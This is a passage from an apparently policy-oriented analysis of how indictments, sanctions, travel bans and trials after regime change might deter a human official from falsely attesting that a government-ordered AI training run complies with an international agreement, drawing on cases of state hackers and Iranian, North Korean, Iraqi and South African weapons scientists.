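The closest case to hers is Xu Zewei's (he is no relation to Yanjun Xu). iTnews' *Alleged 'Hafnium' hacker-for-hire extradited to the United States* describes him as the general manager of Shanghai Powerock, one of several companies that prosecutors say China used to hide its role in hacking. They allege that MSS officers in Shanghai directed him to steal COVID-19 research from American universities in 2020. They also accuse him of taking part in Hafnium, a campaign that exploited flaws in Microsoft's email servers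 and, according to the FBI, compromised more than 12,700 American organisations.

Italian police arrested Xu in Milan in July 2025. KRIS TV's *Chinese national extradited to the US to face charges for hacking COVID-19* reports that Italy extradited him in April 2026 and that he appeared in a Houston court on 27 April to face nine counts. His co-defendant, Zhang Yu, a director of another Shanghai company, was still at large, and no court had yet tested the allegations against either man.

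Like the technical chief, Xu allegedly ran part of a private company while taking orders from a ministry, but the money may have mattered more to him than it would to her. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese National Extradited Over Silk Typhoon Cyber Campaign*, US officials say that such contractors collected data widely and could sell whatever the government didn't want. A contractor like that has a business to protect, but he also earns something from each crime, whereas an honest technical chief would gain only her government's goodwill from a false attestation.

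### Secret charges and public ones

Prosecutors can announce an indictment or keep it sealed until they arrest the defendant. Announcing it makes the allegations public but also alerts the defendant to the risk of traveling. Sealing it avoids that warning and makes an arrest more likely, but the indictment can't deter anyone or support a diplomatic protest while it remains secret.

The indictment against Xu Zewei dates from November 2023, but prosecutors kept it sealed until after his arrest. They had done the same with the charges against Yanjun Xu. Both men went to Europe before the United States had given any public notice that it wanted them.

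A recent Iranian case allows a rough comparison between men who were publicly charged and one who at first was not. In March 2018 prosecutors publicly charged nine men connected with the Mabna Institute, an Iranian company accused of hacking universities for the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Amir Barati was not among them. Police in Montenegro arrested him in the seaside town of Kotor in June 2026, according to Iran International's *Iranian wanted in US over IRGC-linked hacking case arrested in Montenegro* (2026). He was there on holiday, according to Greig's *Iranian accused of hacking American universities extradited from Montenegro* (2026). Prosecutors did not publish an indictment naming him until August. It charged 17 people, including the original nine, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *17 Iranians Charged with Conducting Massive Cyber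 Theft Campaign* (2026). Montenegro extradited Barati around the end of September.

*In Rare Move, Alleged Iranian State Hacker Extradited to US* (Arghire, 2026) treats the extradition as an exception. Kurir's *HAKER UHAPŠEN U CRNOJ GORI NAPADAO 5 AMERIČKIH VLADINIH AGENCIJA*, a Serbian account of that article, gives the usual explanation for why such extraditions are rare, which is that hackers linked to the Iranian government generally work from Iran and avoid countries that have extradition treaties with the United States.

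Arrests are rare partly because public charges restrict where the accused can safely travel. A man who hasn't left Iran for eight years has suffered some penalty for what he did. But staying at home is also the easiest way to live with a charge, and he can keep working there as a hacker, just as useful to the state as before.

Prosecutors with evidence against the technical chief would face the same choice. They could charge her publicly, which would expose the violation but keep her from travelling abroad again, or they could wait to arrest her at her next foreign conference. Waiting makes sense if the main aim is to punish her. If an illegal training run is still going on, other governments will probably want to expose it as soon as they can.

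### The disputed success of 2015

Supporters of the charges often point to an understanding Presidents Obama and Xi reached in September 2015. Each government promised not to use hacking to steal trade secrets for its companies. Security firms then reported a large fall in Chinese thefts from American businesses.

Hinck and Maurer think the 2014 charges against the five Chinese officers helped to bring this about, but a less famous case may have mattered more. In June 2014 Canadian police arrested Su Bin, a Chinese businessman who had told military hackers which files to steal about the C-17 transport aircraft and the F-35 fighter. John Carlin, who led the Justice Department's early work on these cases, later wrote that the arrest had "a large impact on Chinese thinking". Carlin was not a neutral judge, but his claim is plausible because the Chinese government could ignore an indictment more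 easily than the loss of someone who knew about its operations.

The effect of the charges is hard to separate from that of other events at the time. The United States was also preparing sanctions over the thefts in the weeks before Xi's visit. FireEye, an American security company, dated the start of the decline to the middle of 2014, more than a year before the understanding, which suggests the promise itself didn't start it. FireEye thought China's military reforms were one of the causes. The timing fits the charges of May 2014 quite well, but it also fits the reforms.

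The improvement also didn't last. By late 2017 and early 2018 researchers were reporting more Chinese hacking for trade secrets, and some thought the work had moved from the army to the Ministry of State Security. In December 2018 prosecutors charged two men over a 12-year campaign against companies that run other firms' computer systems, and senior US officials accused China of breaking its promise. Twelve allied governments criticised China's behaviour. The charges gave those governments something specific to cite, as Hinck and Maurer argue, but the campaign had continued despite the earlier charges.

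At most, the 2015 episode is evidence that charges can help put pressure on a government. It doesn't show that any Chinese officer refused an order because he feared an American court. If the Chinese leadership did cut back the thefts, it presumably told the hackers to stop, and they obeyed as they had before. Similar pressure might help an agreement on AI, but it wouldn't depend on the technical chief being afraid to sign.

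### Has anyone refused the work?

After Xu Zewei's extradition, an FBI official called him one of many contractors that China uses to obscure its part in hacking and warned that others face similar risks, according to IANS's *China-linked hacker extradited to US*. The warning is aimed at the right people because, as Hinck and Maurer point out, contractors have at least some choice about whether to work for a state, usually more than its officers do.

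In November 2017 prosecutors unsealed charges against three employees of Boyusec, a Chinese security firm that researchers had linked to the MSS, and the firm disbanded within about a month. That looks like at least temporary disruption. It would be evidence of deterrence only if the employees stopped hacking for the government, and they could have moved to another contractor.

Hinck and Maurer conclude that the charges don't appear to have hurt hostile states enough to make them stop. They leave open whether travel restrictions will make it harder for Iran to recruit talented young hackers. The effect on recruitment is more relevant to attestations, but arrest figures can't measure it. A programmer who turns down a ministry contractor because she hopes to study in Germany will never appear in a court file. Both datasets contain only people who allegedly took the work, so they would look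 much the same whether the charges had deterred nobody or a fifth of possible recruits.

Better evidence would come from the labour market. If the charges deterred people, contractors might have to raise pay after each round, or people with foreign degrees might stop applying. Hinck and Maurer had no data of this kind. Interviews with former contractors would also help, though people who have left a country's intelligence industry may not be typical of those who stay.

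Some of the apparent evidence against deterrence is weak for similar reasons. Prosecutors charged three GRU officers in July 2018 and again in October, but the second indictment concerned hacking that ended in May, so it doesn't show that the first charges had no effect. Also in October 2018, the FBI warned that North Korea would go on attacking banks despite the charges against one of its hackers. This is little evidence about individual choices, because North Korean hackers can hardly refuse orders and the state could replace any who did.

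The stronger evidence against deterrence is what a few people did when the risk was already public. Serebriakov kept working for the GRU after his indictment and was apparently promoted. Prosecutors say Xu Zewei began hacking universities in early 2020, after they had publicly charged Chinese contractors at least twice. If the allegations are true, those charges didn't stop him from taking the work. They also didn't stop him from going to Italy five years later, so he may never have thought they were relevant to him.

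Two or three careers are too few to show whether indictments deter state hackers. Still, the burden of proof should fall on those who claim a large effect, because after 12 years of charges there is very little sign that hackers are afraid, despite many statements that they should be. Serving officers seem almost unaffected. Charges may discourage some contractors, particularly those who want to live or do business abroad, but nobody knows how many. The most visible effect on people already in the work is that they travel less.

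### What prisoner exchanges do to the threat

Yanjun Xu served about a third of his sentence, or about six and a half years counting from his arrest in Belgium. In November 2024 the United States sent him back to China in an exchange that freed three Americans from Chinese prisons.

Others went home sooner. Nima Golestaneh, an Iranian arrested in Turkey, pleaded guilty in December 2015 to helping hack an engineering company in Vermont. The next month President Obama gave him a conditional pardon as part of the diplomacy around the nuclear agreement with Iran. Machtiger notes that the United States has often returned convicted or captured spies before they served their full sentences. In 2010 it sent ten Russian agents home less than two weeks after arresting them. The United States has also exchanged ordinary criminals. Roman Seleznev, a Russian who stole credit card numbers for profit, was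 serving 27 years when he went home in a large exchange in August 2024.

The possibility of a prisoner exchange makes prison less frightening, because a 20-year sentence may turn out to mean six years or two weeks. But the signer would still be arrested in a foreign airport and spend months or years in a cell, without knowing whether her government would trade for her. Governments don't trade for everyone. Russia had little reason to bargain for Baratov, a Canadian freelancer, but a ministry would probably want the technical chief back badly, since she could describe the whole secret project.

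The possibility of a prisoner exchange gives a defendant who acted for a state a reason to keep quiet. Prosecutors normally offer a shorter sentence to a defendant who explains what happened and who gave the orders, and her account would be extremely valuable to other governments. But her own government can offer to get her out if she says nothing. Once she has talked, it has less reason to rescue her and more reason to punish her when she gets home. The possibility of an exchange therefore weakens the sentence as a deterrent and makes it less likely that a trial will reveal the state's part in the violation.

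Prisoner exchanges also affect the country that makes the arrest, because a government that wants someone back needs a prisoner to offer. Nine days after Canadian police arrested the Huawei executive Meng Wanzhou for extradition, China detained two Canadians, Michael Kovrig and Michael Spavor. It released them in September 2021, within hours of her leaving Canada. Any country that arrested the technical chief would have to consider the risk to its own citizens in the ordering state. A small country with many students or businesspeople there might decide not to arrest her when she changes planes.

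Treaty drafters could forbid members to release a convicted signer early, but a president who could bring home three innocent people by breaking that rule would probably break it. A more realistic rule would require the forum state to publish the evidence before any release, so that other governments would still have the proof if the prisoner were exchanged.

### Which of them the signer resembles

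The technical chief has foreign customers and co-authors, which puts her among the people with careers abroad. An indictment would take away working relationships abroad that a GRU officer probably never had.

The record of state hackers may also understate how strongly the threat of foreign charges would affect the technical chief. People who care a great deal about foreign travel or a clean reputation are less likely to become state hackers, so one would expect foreign charges to have little effect on those who do. The technical chief took a job at an AI lab before the order came. She never chose a career in which foreign prosecution was a risk, so the threat could weigh more heavily on her.

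On the other hand, the technical chief has fewer ways to act on her fear than a programmer does. A programmer can turn down a contractor's offer and take another job, and the ministry may never learn his reasons. The technical chief already holds her post, and the ministry is waiting for her signature, so it would notice if she refused. It is safer for her to sign and then stay in her own country, which is how most publicly charged hackers appear to deal with the foreign threat. The state that ordered the violation would lose very little if she did this, unless the agreement required her to travel to sign.

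According to a broadcaster's report that Greig cites, Iran's Intelligence Ministry arrested Barati in 2010 and coerced him into working for it for several years. He left Iran in 2021, changed his name and became a Turkish citizen. If that account is right, escaping the government that used him put him within reach of the police in Montenegro, a risk that colleagues who stayed in Iran did not run.

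A signer who had lied for a year and was thinking of escaping would notice this. Foreign prosecutors could frighten her into staying with the ministry and continuing to sign. To avoid that, they would need to promise leniency in advance to any signer who leaves and tells the inspectors what she knows, and to keep the promise the first time someone relied on it.

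## What sanctions and travel bans on weapons scientists have achieved

A sanctions listing needs no arrest or trial, so it could reach the technical chief even if she never leaves home. For about twenty years, governments have listed people who work on secret weapons programmes, mainly in Iran and North Korea. Many of them resemble her more than hackers do, because they were senior scientists and managers doing technical work their government wanted.

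### How a listing works

The UN's list for Iran began with Security Council *Resolution 1737 (2006)*, which demanded that Iran suspend uranium enrichment and named 12 people and 10 organisations in an annex. The Council also set up the 1737 Committee, made up of all its members, which had the power to add names.

Every state had to freeze the funds and other assets that the listed people owned or controlled on its territory, and to stop anyone there from giving them money. The owner still owns the frozen money, which can go on earning interest, but can't spend it. A government can release enough for food, rent, medicine, taxes and legal fees if it tells the committee and the committee doesn't object within five working days. Extraordinary expenses need the committee's approval.

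Consulates and border police enforce travel bans by refusing a visa or turning the traveller back, but they don't arrest anyone for being on the list. A state never has to keep out its own citizens, and the committee can approve a trip on humanitarian grounds. The Council also told states to take account of the legal privileges of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which holds its meetings in Vienna. An AI agreement that required signers to come to Vienna would need a similar exemption, or a travel ban would keep anyone on the list from signing.

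Only the Council or the committee can remove a name from the UN list. Under a procedure the Council created in December 2006, a listed person can petition a UN office, which forwards the petition to the governments concerned, including the petitioner's own. If the technical chief wrote that she had stopped helping with the hidden run, the ministry would therefore receive a copy of her petition.

Governments also keep national lists. In the United States, the main one for weapons scientists is based on Executive Order 13382, which President George W. Bush issued in 2005. The order freezes a listed person's property under US jurisdiction, as Orrick's *OFAC sanctions persons connected to an Iran defense entity* (2019) explains, and generally bars Americans from doing business with that person. Foreign banks often refuse to do business with them too, because the banks could lose access to the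 American financial system. An American listing therefore has much more force than a listing by a country whose currency few people need.

### Quicker than a trial, and easier to get wrong

The 2006 annex gives little more than a name and a job for most people on it. It lists Behman Asgarpour, for example, as operational manager at Arak, the site of an Iranian reactor project. The Council told its committee to ask governments for reasons "where possible", but the Council didn't have to show that Asgarpour had committed a crime, and he had no hearing before the freeze took effect.

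National standards are also well below the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt. A British minister needs reasonable grounds to suspect that a person is involved in the activity the sanctions target. American judges ask whether the Treasury had a reasonable basis for its decision, and they let the Treasury rely on classified evidence that the listed person never sees.

European courts have been stricter. In 2010 the EU listed Fulmen, an Iranian company, for allegedly installing electrical equipment at a secret enrichment site near Qom. The EU's lawyers wouldn't produce the evidence, which they said came from confidential sources. The EU's General Court annulled the listing in 2012, and the Court of Justice upheld the annulment in 2013. Governments that learned of the hidden run from a spy could have the same difficulty defending a listing in court.

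The low standard is useful when governments want to act before a training run finishes, but it makes mistakes more likely. Mistakes are unfair, and they also weaken the deterrent. Suppose, for illustration, that governments would list half of the signers who lied and a tenth of those who told the truth. Lying would then add 40 percentage points to a signer's risk of being listed, instead of the 50 it would add if no honest signers were listed. If everyone at a suspect lab were equally likely to be listed, lying would add no risk, and the threat of a listing would give a signer no reason to be honest.

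### Iran, from vigilance to a travel ban

The Council tightened the measures over four years. The dates, votes and terms below come mainly from Starr's *The U.N. Resolutions* and the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolutions on Iran*.

| Resolution | Vote | New names | Travel by listed people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1737, December 2006 | Unanimous | 12 people, 10 organisations | States urged to be vigilant and required to report visits |
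| 1747, March 2007 | Unanimous | 28 people and organisations | States urged to show restraint as well |
| 1803, March 2008 | 14 to 0, one abstention | 13 people, 12 companies | Mandatory ban on five people; reporting for the others |
| 1929, June 2010 | 12 to 2, one abstention | Mostly companies | Mandatory ban extended to the other listed people |

The early wording gave states a lot of discretion. General Mohammad Baqer Zolqadr of Iran's Revolutionary Guards went to Moscow a few weeks after the Council listed him in March 2007, and afterwards cited the trip as proof that the restrictions didn't work. Russia could reply that it only had to report his visit. Sabatini writes in *Economic Sanctions* that the EU had already gone further than the UN by banning the people on the 2006 list from its territory.

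The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1803 (2008)* imposed the first mandatory UN travel ban on five managers and officials in Iran's nuclear programme, including Asgarpour and Mohammad Qannadi, the vice president for research at Iran's atomic energy organisation. Even a mandatory ban depends on the destination country to enforce it. American officials said that Qasem Soleimani, the commander of the Guards' foreign operations force, flew to Moscow in July 2015, when every UN member was supposed to keep him out.

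A scientist's own conduct had little to do with when he came off the UN's Iran sanctions list. In the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran's government agreed to limit its nuclear programme in exchange for sanctions relief. When inspectors confirmed in January 2016 that it had done so, the UN removed roughly half of the listed people, including managers of Iran's declared nuclear sites. Under the same deal, the travel ban on the rest expired in October 2020 and the asset freeze in October 2023. A scientist who had resigned in protest in 2010 would have waited as long as one who stayed, unless a government had taken up his case.

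Britain, France and Germany decided in August 2025 that Iran had broken the deal, so they triggered its "snapback" clause, which restored the UN sanctions on 28 September. Britain then reapplied 121 listings, according to the UK government's *UK reimposes UN sanctions on Iran* (2025). In June 2026 Sanctions Intel's commercial tracker, *UN Iran Sanctions Committee (Resolution 1737)*, counted 43 individuals and 78 organisations on the UN list, which matches the British total.

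One of the 43, the nuclear scientist Fereidoun Abbasi-Davani, has the first UN reference number on the Iran list. Israel killed him in June 2025, but the UK government's *Consolidated List of Financial Sanctions Targets in the UK* (2025) still included him that October and listed him as a member of parliament.

A listed scientist who left Iran's programme today would have no working UN committee to remove his name. Russia and China say that snapback was invalid and that the UN sanctions no longer exist. The 1737 Committee agrees its reports by consensus, according to Security Council Report (2026). In September 2026, Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* reported that the committee was deadlocked and had not met in the year since its revival. About a week later, Russia and China vetoed a one-year extension for its panel of expert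 monitors (The National, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran sanctions*, 2026).

An AI agreement would face this problem sooner, because the United States and China can each veto any Security Council listing, and either could be the state that ordered the violation. Other governments should therefore assume they would have to list the signer themselves.

### SPND and the next generation

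On 22 March 2019, the United States made an unusually direct attempt to affect recruitment by sanctioning 14 people and 17 organisations linked to Iran's Organization of Defensive Innovation and Research, known by its Persian acronym, SPND. The US State Department's *The Imposition of New U.S. Sanctions* (2019) links SPND to Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who led Iran's nuclear weapons programme before 2004 and founded SPND in 2011.

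The officials said SPND kept the old programme's staff together and their skills sharp in case Iran wanted to start again, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reportedly Inspects Iranian Warehouse*. They didn't allege that SPND was building a weapon. One official, quoted in Space War's *US sanctions Iran nuclear researchers warns of future work*, said the sanctions should "make it hard to recruit the next generation of illicit nuclear weapons scientists". Another, quoted in The Jordan Times, said any association with SPND "makes them radioactive".

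It was sensible to target young researchers, because a graduate choosing a first job could still avoid SPND, while someone who had worked on a bomb in 2003 couldn't undo it. The threat of losing conferences and posts abroad also matters to young researchers.

However, the risk to any one employee was small. SPND had employed as many as 1,500 people, according to the State Department figure in The Iran Primer's *U.S. Sanctions Iranians Linked to Nuclear Program*, so the 14 listings covered about 1% of them. The names seem to have come from documents that Israel had taken from an Iranian archive more than a year earlier, as Stone reported in *New U.S. Sanctions Put Spotlight on Iranian Research Institute* (2019). A recruit could reasonably hope that his name would stay secret, but the technical chief could not, because the attestation scheme sends her name abroad.

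Nobody has published evidence that recruitment fell. In *Constraining Iranian Nuclear Scientists* (2020), Mike Pompeo, then US Secretary of State, announced export restrictions on five veterans of Iran's old weapons programme and said that the regime still employed them. In May 2025 the United States sanctioned three more people with links to SPND. The organisation had evidently kept going, though it might have had to pay more or accept weaker applicants.

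Foreign sanctions did not stop Fakhrizadeh or Abbasi-Davani from rising in Iran. The United States sanctioned Fakhrizadeh in 2008, three years before he founded SPND. The UN had listed him even earlier, in the same resolution as Abbasi-Davani, who became head of Iran's atomic energy organisation in 2011. Abbasi-Davani addressed the IAEA's general conference in Vienna in September 2012, while the mandatory travel ban was in force. However, both men are famous because they rose, and a junior scientist who quit after being listed would probably have left no public trace.

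Sanctions can easily fail to influence the person deciding whether to work on weapons. In 2006 the UN Security Council asked all states to prevent the specialised teaching of Iranian nationals in subjects useful to the nuclear and missile programmes. The Netherlands responded by closing some courses and facilities to Iranians in general, which its Supreme Court ruled in 2012 was unjustified discrimination. The policy was also a poor deterrent, because a student who can't study abroad whatever she does has one less reason to turn down the weapons programme.

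### North Korean officials with little to lose abroad

In July 2009, two months after North Korea's second nuclear test, the UN added several senior people in the country's nuclear programme to its sanctions list. The Albanian Foreign Ministry's *UNSC consolidated list of sanctions* (2026) reproduces some of the entries. Ri Je-son had directed the bureau in charge of the programme, Hwang Sok-hwa was a director there, and Ri Hong-sop had run the Yongbyon research centre. None of their entries includes a passport number. The document also lists three officials of Tanchon Commercial Bank, which handled money for North Korean arms sales, and two of those entries do include a passport number.

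Six entries prove little, and a blank may mean only that no foreign government had seen the person's passport. But foreign governments are probably more likely to have seen the passport of a banker who works abroad than that of a nuclear official who stays in Pyongyang. Ordinary North Koreans can't leave without permission, and the state watches its weapons scientists closely, so a foreign travel ban barely restricts them. They are also unlikely to have savings in a foreign bank.

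Ri Je-son became minister of atomic energy industry in April 2014, nearly five years after the UN listed him. Ri Hong-sop later headed the country's Nuclear Weapons Institute. North Korea has tested four more nuclear devices since the 2009 listings. The listings had little chance of deterring these men, because the asset freeze and travel ban had so little to restrict and refusing an order could have been fatal.

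The same listing would more strongly affect a bank official who needed to open accounts in China or meet buyers abroad. It could make him less effective at his work even if it didn't make him regret it.

### What the success rates measure

The Targeted Sanctions Consortium, an international group of researchers led by Thomas Biersteker and Sue Eckert, made the distinction between three purposes central to its study of UN targeted sanctions, the largest to date. Sanctions can coerce a target into changing its behaviour, constrain it by cutting off money, weapons or other things it needs, or signal that it has broken an international norm.

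The Consortium divided UN sanctions since 1991 into 63 episodes, starting a new one whenever the sanctions or the political circumstances changed substantially. For each purpose, researchers scored how far the UN had got what it wanted and how much the sanctions had contributed. They counted an episode as effective only if the outcome scored at least four out of five and the sanctions had contributed at least modestly. By that test, sanctions coerced their targets in about 10% of episodes, and constrained them or sent an effective signal in a little over a quarter.

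The first figure is a success rate for whole episodes, so it doesn't mean that a listing has a one-in-ten chance of changing a scientist's mind. The target in an episode is usually a government or an armed group, and the pressures on it can include arms embargoes, trade restrictions, negotiations and sometimes military force as well as individual listings. If Iran had stopped enriching uranium because it couldn't sell oil, the episode could have counted as a success even if every listed scientist had kept working. If three scientists had resigned and Iran had replaced them, the scores would hardly have changed.

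Like the counts of hacking indictments, the study leaves out people who avoided the work out of fear, so its rates could understate deterrence. The rates could also overstate the effect of listings, since other measures contributed to the successes.

The higher rate for constraint has little bearing on attestations. Sanctions make it harder for a procurement agent to buy parts, but the technical chief can sign a form without access to foreign banks. Signalling fits the case better, because other governments could put her on a sanctions list to show that they regard a false attestation as serious, whether or not this influences the next signer.

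### When the penalty was death

Some Iranian scientists have faced assassination, a much worse threat than sanctions. Between January 2010 and January 2012, attackers killed four men whom Iran described as nuclear scientists or specialists. Abbasi-Davani escaped a bomb attached to his car in November 2010. Iran blamed Israel, which didn't publicly claim the attacks. In November 2020, gunfire killed Fakhrizadeh on a road outside Tehran despite his bodyguards. Israel openly killed scientists, including Abbasi-Davani, during its war with Iran in June 2025. Its ambassador to France said it had killed at least 14.

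There is some evidence that the early attacks frightened scientists. Ronen Bergman, an Israeli journalist, wrote in *The New York Times Magazine* in 2012 that Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, used the term "white defection" for frightened scientists asking to move to civilian projects. Mossad had an obvious interest in believing this, and no outsider could check how many had asked or whether their superiors had agreed. But the claim is plausible, and the behaviour it describes is closer to what an attestation scheme is meant to produce than anything in the record of sanctions.

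Enough scientists stayed in Iran's nuclear programme or joined it for the work to continue, whatever effect the killings had on individuals. Iran more than doubled its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, between late 2010 and late 2013. In April 2021, five months after Fakhrizadeh's death, it began enriching to 60%, much closer to weapons grade than before. France's UN ambassador said in September 2026 that Iran had more than 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to that level, enough for about ten bombs, according to Arab News.

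The effect of the June 2025 killings is harder to judge because Israel and the United States also bombed the sites where the scientists worked, and inspectors have since lost access to those sites. If Iran has enriched less uranium since then, outsiders cannot tell how much of the drop is due to fear among staff and how much to damaged equipment.

Killing scientists is not an acceptable way to enforce treaties, but its results set a rough limit on what milder penalties can do. If the risk of death didn't drive most scientists out of a large programme, frozen savings and refused visas are very unlikely to. The comparison is imperfect, because an attack can make people angry or patriotic, and resigning doesn't protect a scientist whom a foreign government wants dead for what he knows. Sanctions can be more selective and can be lifted for scientists who quit. They might therefore persuade some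 scientists who would only become more determined if attacked, though probably too few to stop a government that can find replacements.

### Signers who would feel a listing

The technical chief has more to lose than most of the Iranians and North Koreans on these lists. Suppose she owns a flat in London, holds shares in an American chip company and has a daughter at a Canadian university. If she were listed, she couldn't sell the flat or the shares without a licence, and a bank would probably reject her next tuition payment. Conference organisers would withdraw their invitations. Her American co-authors would need legal advice before working with her again, and many would decide it wasn't worth the trouble.

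Losing colleagues may be worse for a signer than losing money, because her government can replace her savings, and might well do so if it needs her, but can't restore her place in an international field. A signer who works in a closed military lab, keeps her money in her own country and publishes nothing would lose very little. Someone near retirement would also have less of a career to protect than a 35-year-old researcher.

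The effect of a listing depends on who issues it. American sanctions could cut a Chinese executive off from dollars, American suppliers and perhaps her foreign banks. An American executive listed by China would lose access to China, which could hurt if her lab does business there but might otherwise be only an inconvenience. China sanctioned Pompeo and 27 other Americans in January 2021, and he has continued his public career in the United States.

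The best evidence that being sanctioned can change the behaviour of someone like the technical chief comes from outside weapons work. Arkady Volozh, a co-founder of the Russian technology company Yandex, resigned as its chief executive in June 2022, when the EU sanctioned him after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In August 2023 he publicly called the invasion barbaric, and in March 2024 the EU took him off its list. He had lived in Israel for years, so he could criticise the Russian government at less risk than an employee in Moscow, and he may have opposed the war from the start. Still, the sanctions gave him a reason to cut his ties and speak out.

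Volozh could act to get himself off the sanctions list, which the Iranians waiting for a nuclear deal mostly couldn't. An AI agreement should give the people it lists the same ability. Governments could announce in advance that they will list anyone who knowingly signs a false attestation, and remove any signer who tells the inspectors what she knows, whatever her government does. They should also exempt her from the travel ban if she wants to leave and talk, because otherwise a border guard might send her back to the state she was trying to escape.

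## What happened to weapons scientists after a change of regime

A signer who stays in her own country and keeps her money there has little to fear from foreign indictments or sanctions. She could still be held liable later if the government that gave the order fell, because new prosecutors could open the ministry's files, question her colleagues and arrest her.

No government has fallen after ordering a hidden AI training run, so this section again relies on analogous cases. The governments of Iraq, South Africa, Libya and Syria secretly built weapons and later lost power.

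### How often anyone stands trial

*Explaining the Deterrence Effect of Human Rights Prosecutions for Transitional Countries* (Hunjoon Kim and Kathryn Sikkink, 2010) covers 100 countries that had gone through a political transition. In 48 of them, prosecutors brought at least one case against officials for human rights crimes between 1980 and 2004. The dataset described in *Transitional Justice in the World, 1970–2007* (Olsen, Payne and Reiter, 2010) contains 424 amnesties and 267 trials.

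About half of transitions lead to some prosecution. The risk to any one official is much smaller, since a single case is enough to put a country among the 48. Both datasets concern abuses such as torture and killing. Nobody seems to have published a similar count for weapons work, let alone for false statements about it.

### Iraq: detention without charge

After invading Iraq in March 2003, the United States listed the 55 members of Saddam Hussein's government it most wanted to capture. One was Amir al-Saadi, a chemist who had been Iraq's main contact with UN weapons inspectors. He gave himself up that April, still insisting that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons. The American-led search that followed found only old, abandoned munitions, but al-Saadi stayed in custody until 2005.

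Rihab Taha's position was closer to the technical chief's. She was a leading figure in Iraq's biological weapons programme and helped to hide it from inspectors until 1995. They were told that a plant producing anthrax and botulinum toxin made animal feed. The Independent's *US frees 'Dr Germ and Mrs Anthrax' in Iraq* reports that American forces held her and Huda Ammash, a biologist and senior member of the ruling party, for more than two and a half years without charge. A US military spokesman told The Daily Star, in *'Dr Anthrax' among dozens ex-Saddam officials freed* (2005), that many of the detainees had at first been possible war-crimes suspects or material witnesses.

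The detained Iraqi weapons scientists went free in December 2005. A week later, Iraq's national security adviser said he wanted to arrest them again. Dawn's *Iraqi govt hints at rearresting Saddam aides* reported that the lawyer for Ammash, one of the scientists, called the announcement of arrest warrants "pure theatre" and said the Iraqi government had agreed to the releases on condition that the prisoners left the country.

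Two and a half years in a cell is a serious penalty, but it was a poor deterrent to lying because al-Saadi, whose denial was largely true, also spent more than a year and a half in custody. Some of Ammash's foreign colleagues also stood by her. So many academics raised her case that the American Association for the Advancement of Science issued a statement about her detention, according to Times Higher Education's *No release from house of cards*.

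Other scientists did better by being useful. Mahdi Obeidi, who had run Iraq's centrifuge programme, gave the CIA parts and drawings he had buried in his garden in 1991, and the United States let him and his family immigrate. In December 2003 the US State Department announced a programme to find civilian work for Iraqi weapons experts, with an initial budget of $2 million. It paid some of them monthly stipends, partly to keep them from selling their skills elsewhere.

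Iraqi courts gave their harshest punishments to people who had used the weapons. Ali Hassan al-Majid, who directed the gas attacks on Iraqi Kurds, was hanged in 2010 after being convicted of genocide and crimes against humanity.

The heaviest known sentence for helping to make the weapons came from a foreign court. Frans van Anraat, a Dutch trader, had sold Iraq more than a thousand tonnes of thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas. Italian police arrested him in 1989 at the request of the United States, but he was released and fled to Baghdad, where he lived until the invasion. Dutch police arrested him in December 2004, and a year later a court in The Hague sentenced him to 15 years for complicity in war crimes. The sentence was raised to 17 years on appeal and later reduced to 16 and a half.

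Regime change mattered here because van Anraat lost his refuge. The rest of the case is less useful as a model for attestations, because he was a private trader who worked for profit, the Netherlands could try him as its own citizen, and prosecutors could point to people the gas had killed. The Dutch judges also had to find that he knew what Iraq would do with the chemical. If Iraq had stored the gas and never used it, they couldn't have convicted him of complicity in war crimes.

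### South Africa: one long trial

Project Coast was apartheid South Africa's secret chemical and biological weapons programme. Its head, the military doctor Wouter Basson, is probably the best-known weapons scientist to stand criminal trial after his government lost power.

President F. W. de Klerk removed Wouter Basson, the head of apartheid South Africa's biological weapons programme, before the change of government. De Klerk had asked for the suspension of people involved in covert abuses, and his generals named 23 people, including Basson, according to Daily Maverick's *De Klerk shocked when Project Coast revealed as apartheid biological weapons programme* (2026). The state railways then hired Basson. Nelson Mandela's government took him back into the military medical service in 1995, after Britain and the United States had expressed alarm about his trips to Libya.

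Prosecutors might never have had a serious case against Basson if he had followed his superiors' orders to copy the project's papers onto disks and shred the originals. Police later found three trunks of documents at his home, and most of the charges came from that discovery.

His trial began in October 1999 with 67 counts, including murder, fraud and drug offences. Daily Maverick's *How Mbeki’s NPA failed to hold Wouter Basson accountable* (2026) gives several reasons why it failed:

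- Judge Willie Hartzenberg threw out charges of conspiring to murder people abroad, ruling that South African law hadn't reached those acts at the time.
- He refused to admit the record of a four-day intelligence debriefing of Basson.
- Many prosecution witnesses had taken part in covert operations themselves and had received or expected immunity, so the defence could say they were shifting the blame.
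- The new prosecuting authority had too few lawyers with the right expertise for a 30-month trial with more than 150 witnesses.

Hartzenberg acquitted Basson of all charges in April 2002. The lead prosecutor had accused the judge of bias and asked him to step down, as Daily Maverick's *Dr Delay* (2026) recounts. In 2005 the Constitutional Court ruled that Hartzenberg had been wrong to dismiss the conspiracy charges, but prosecutors decided not to try Basson again.

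None of the 67 counts against Wouter Basson, who led South Africa's Project Coast, was for making a biological weapon. South Africa had ratified the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975, but the non-proliferation law discussed in *Peace-driven science rises from the ashes of apartheid-era bioterrorism* (James, Beng and Uhlig, 2026) dates only from 1993, when the project was winding down. The new prosecutors could not charge a breach of the treaty that had not been made a crime in domestic law.

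Basson's profession came closer to punishing him. The Health Professions Council, which licenses South African doctors, received complaints about him from around 2000. On 18 December 2013 its committee acquitted him on two charges and part of a third and found him guilty on the rest, according to a later judgment of the North Gauteng High Court. The committee decided that military orders didn't release him from his duties as a doctor.

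The committee never settled on a penalty. Basson objected that two of its members belonged to medical associations that had campaigned for his removal from the register, and the High Court agreed with him in 2019. The council lost its final attempt to appeal in 2020. Venter's *Gauteng High Court denies Dr Basson’s request to halt disciplinary proceedings* reports that Basson then asked for the case to be halted permanently, arguing that the events were 40 to 45 years old and that he had acted on orders as a soldier. Judge Irene de Vos refused his request around the start of April 2026. Al-Ahed News' *Apartheid-Era Doctor Loses Bid to Halt Disciplinary Case* reports that the court later refused him leave to appeal.

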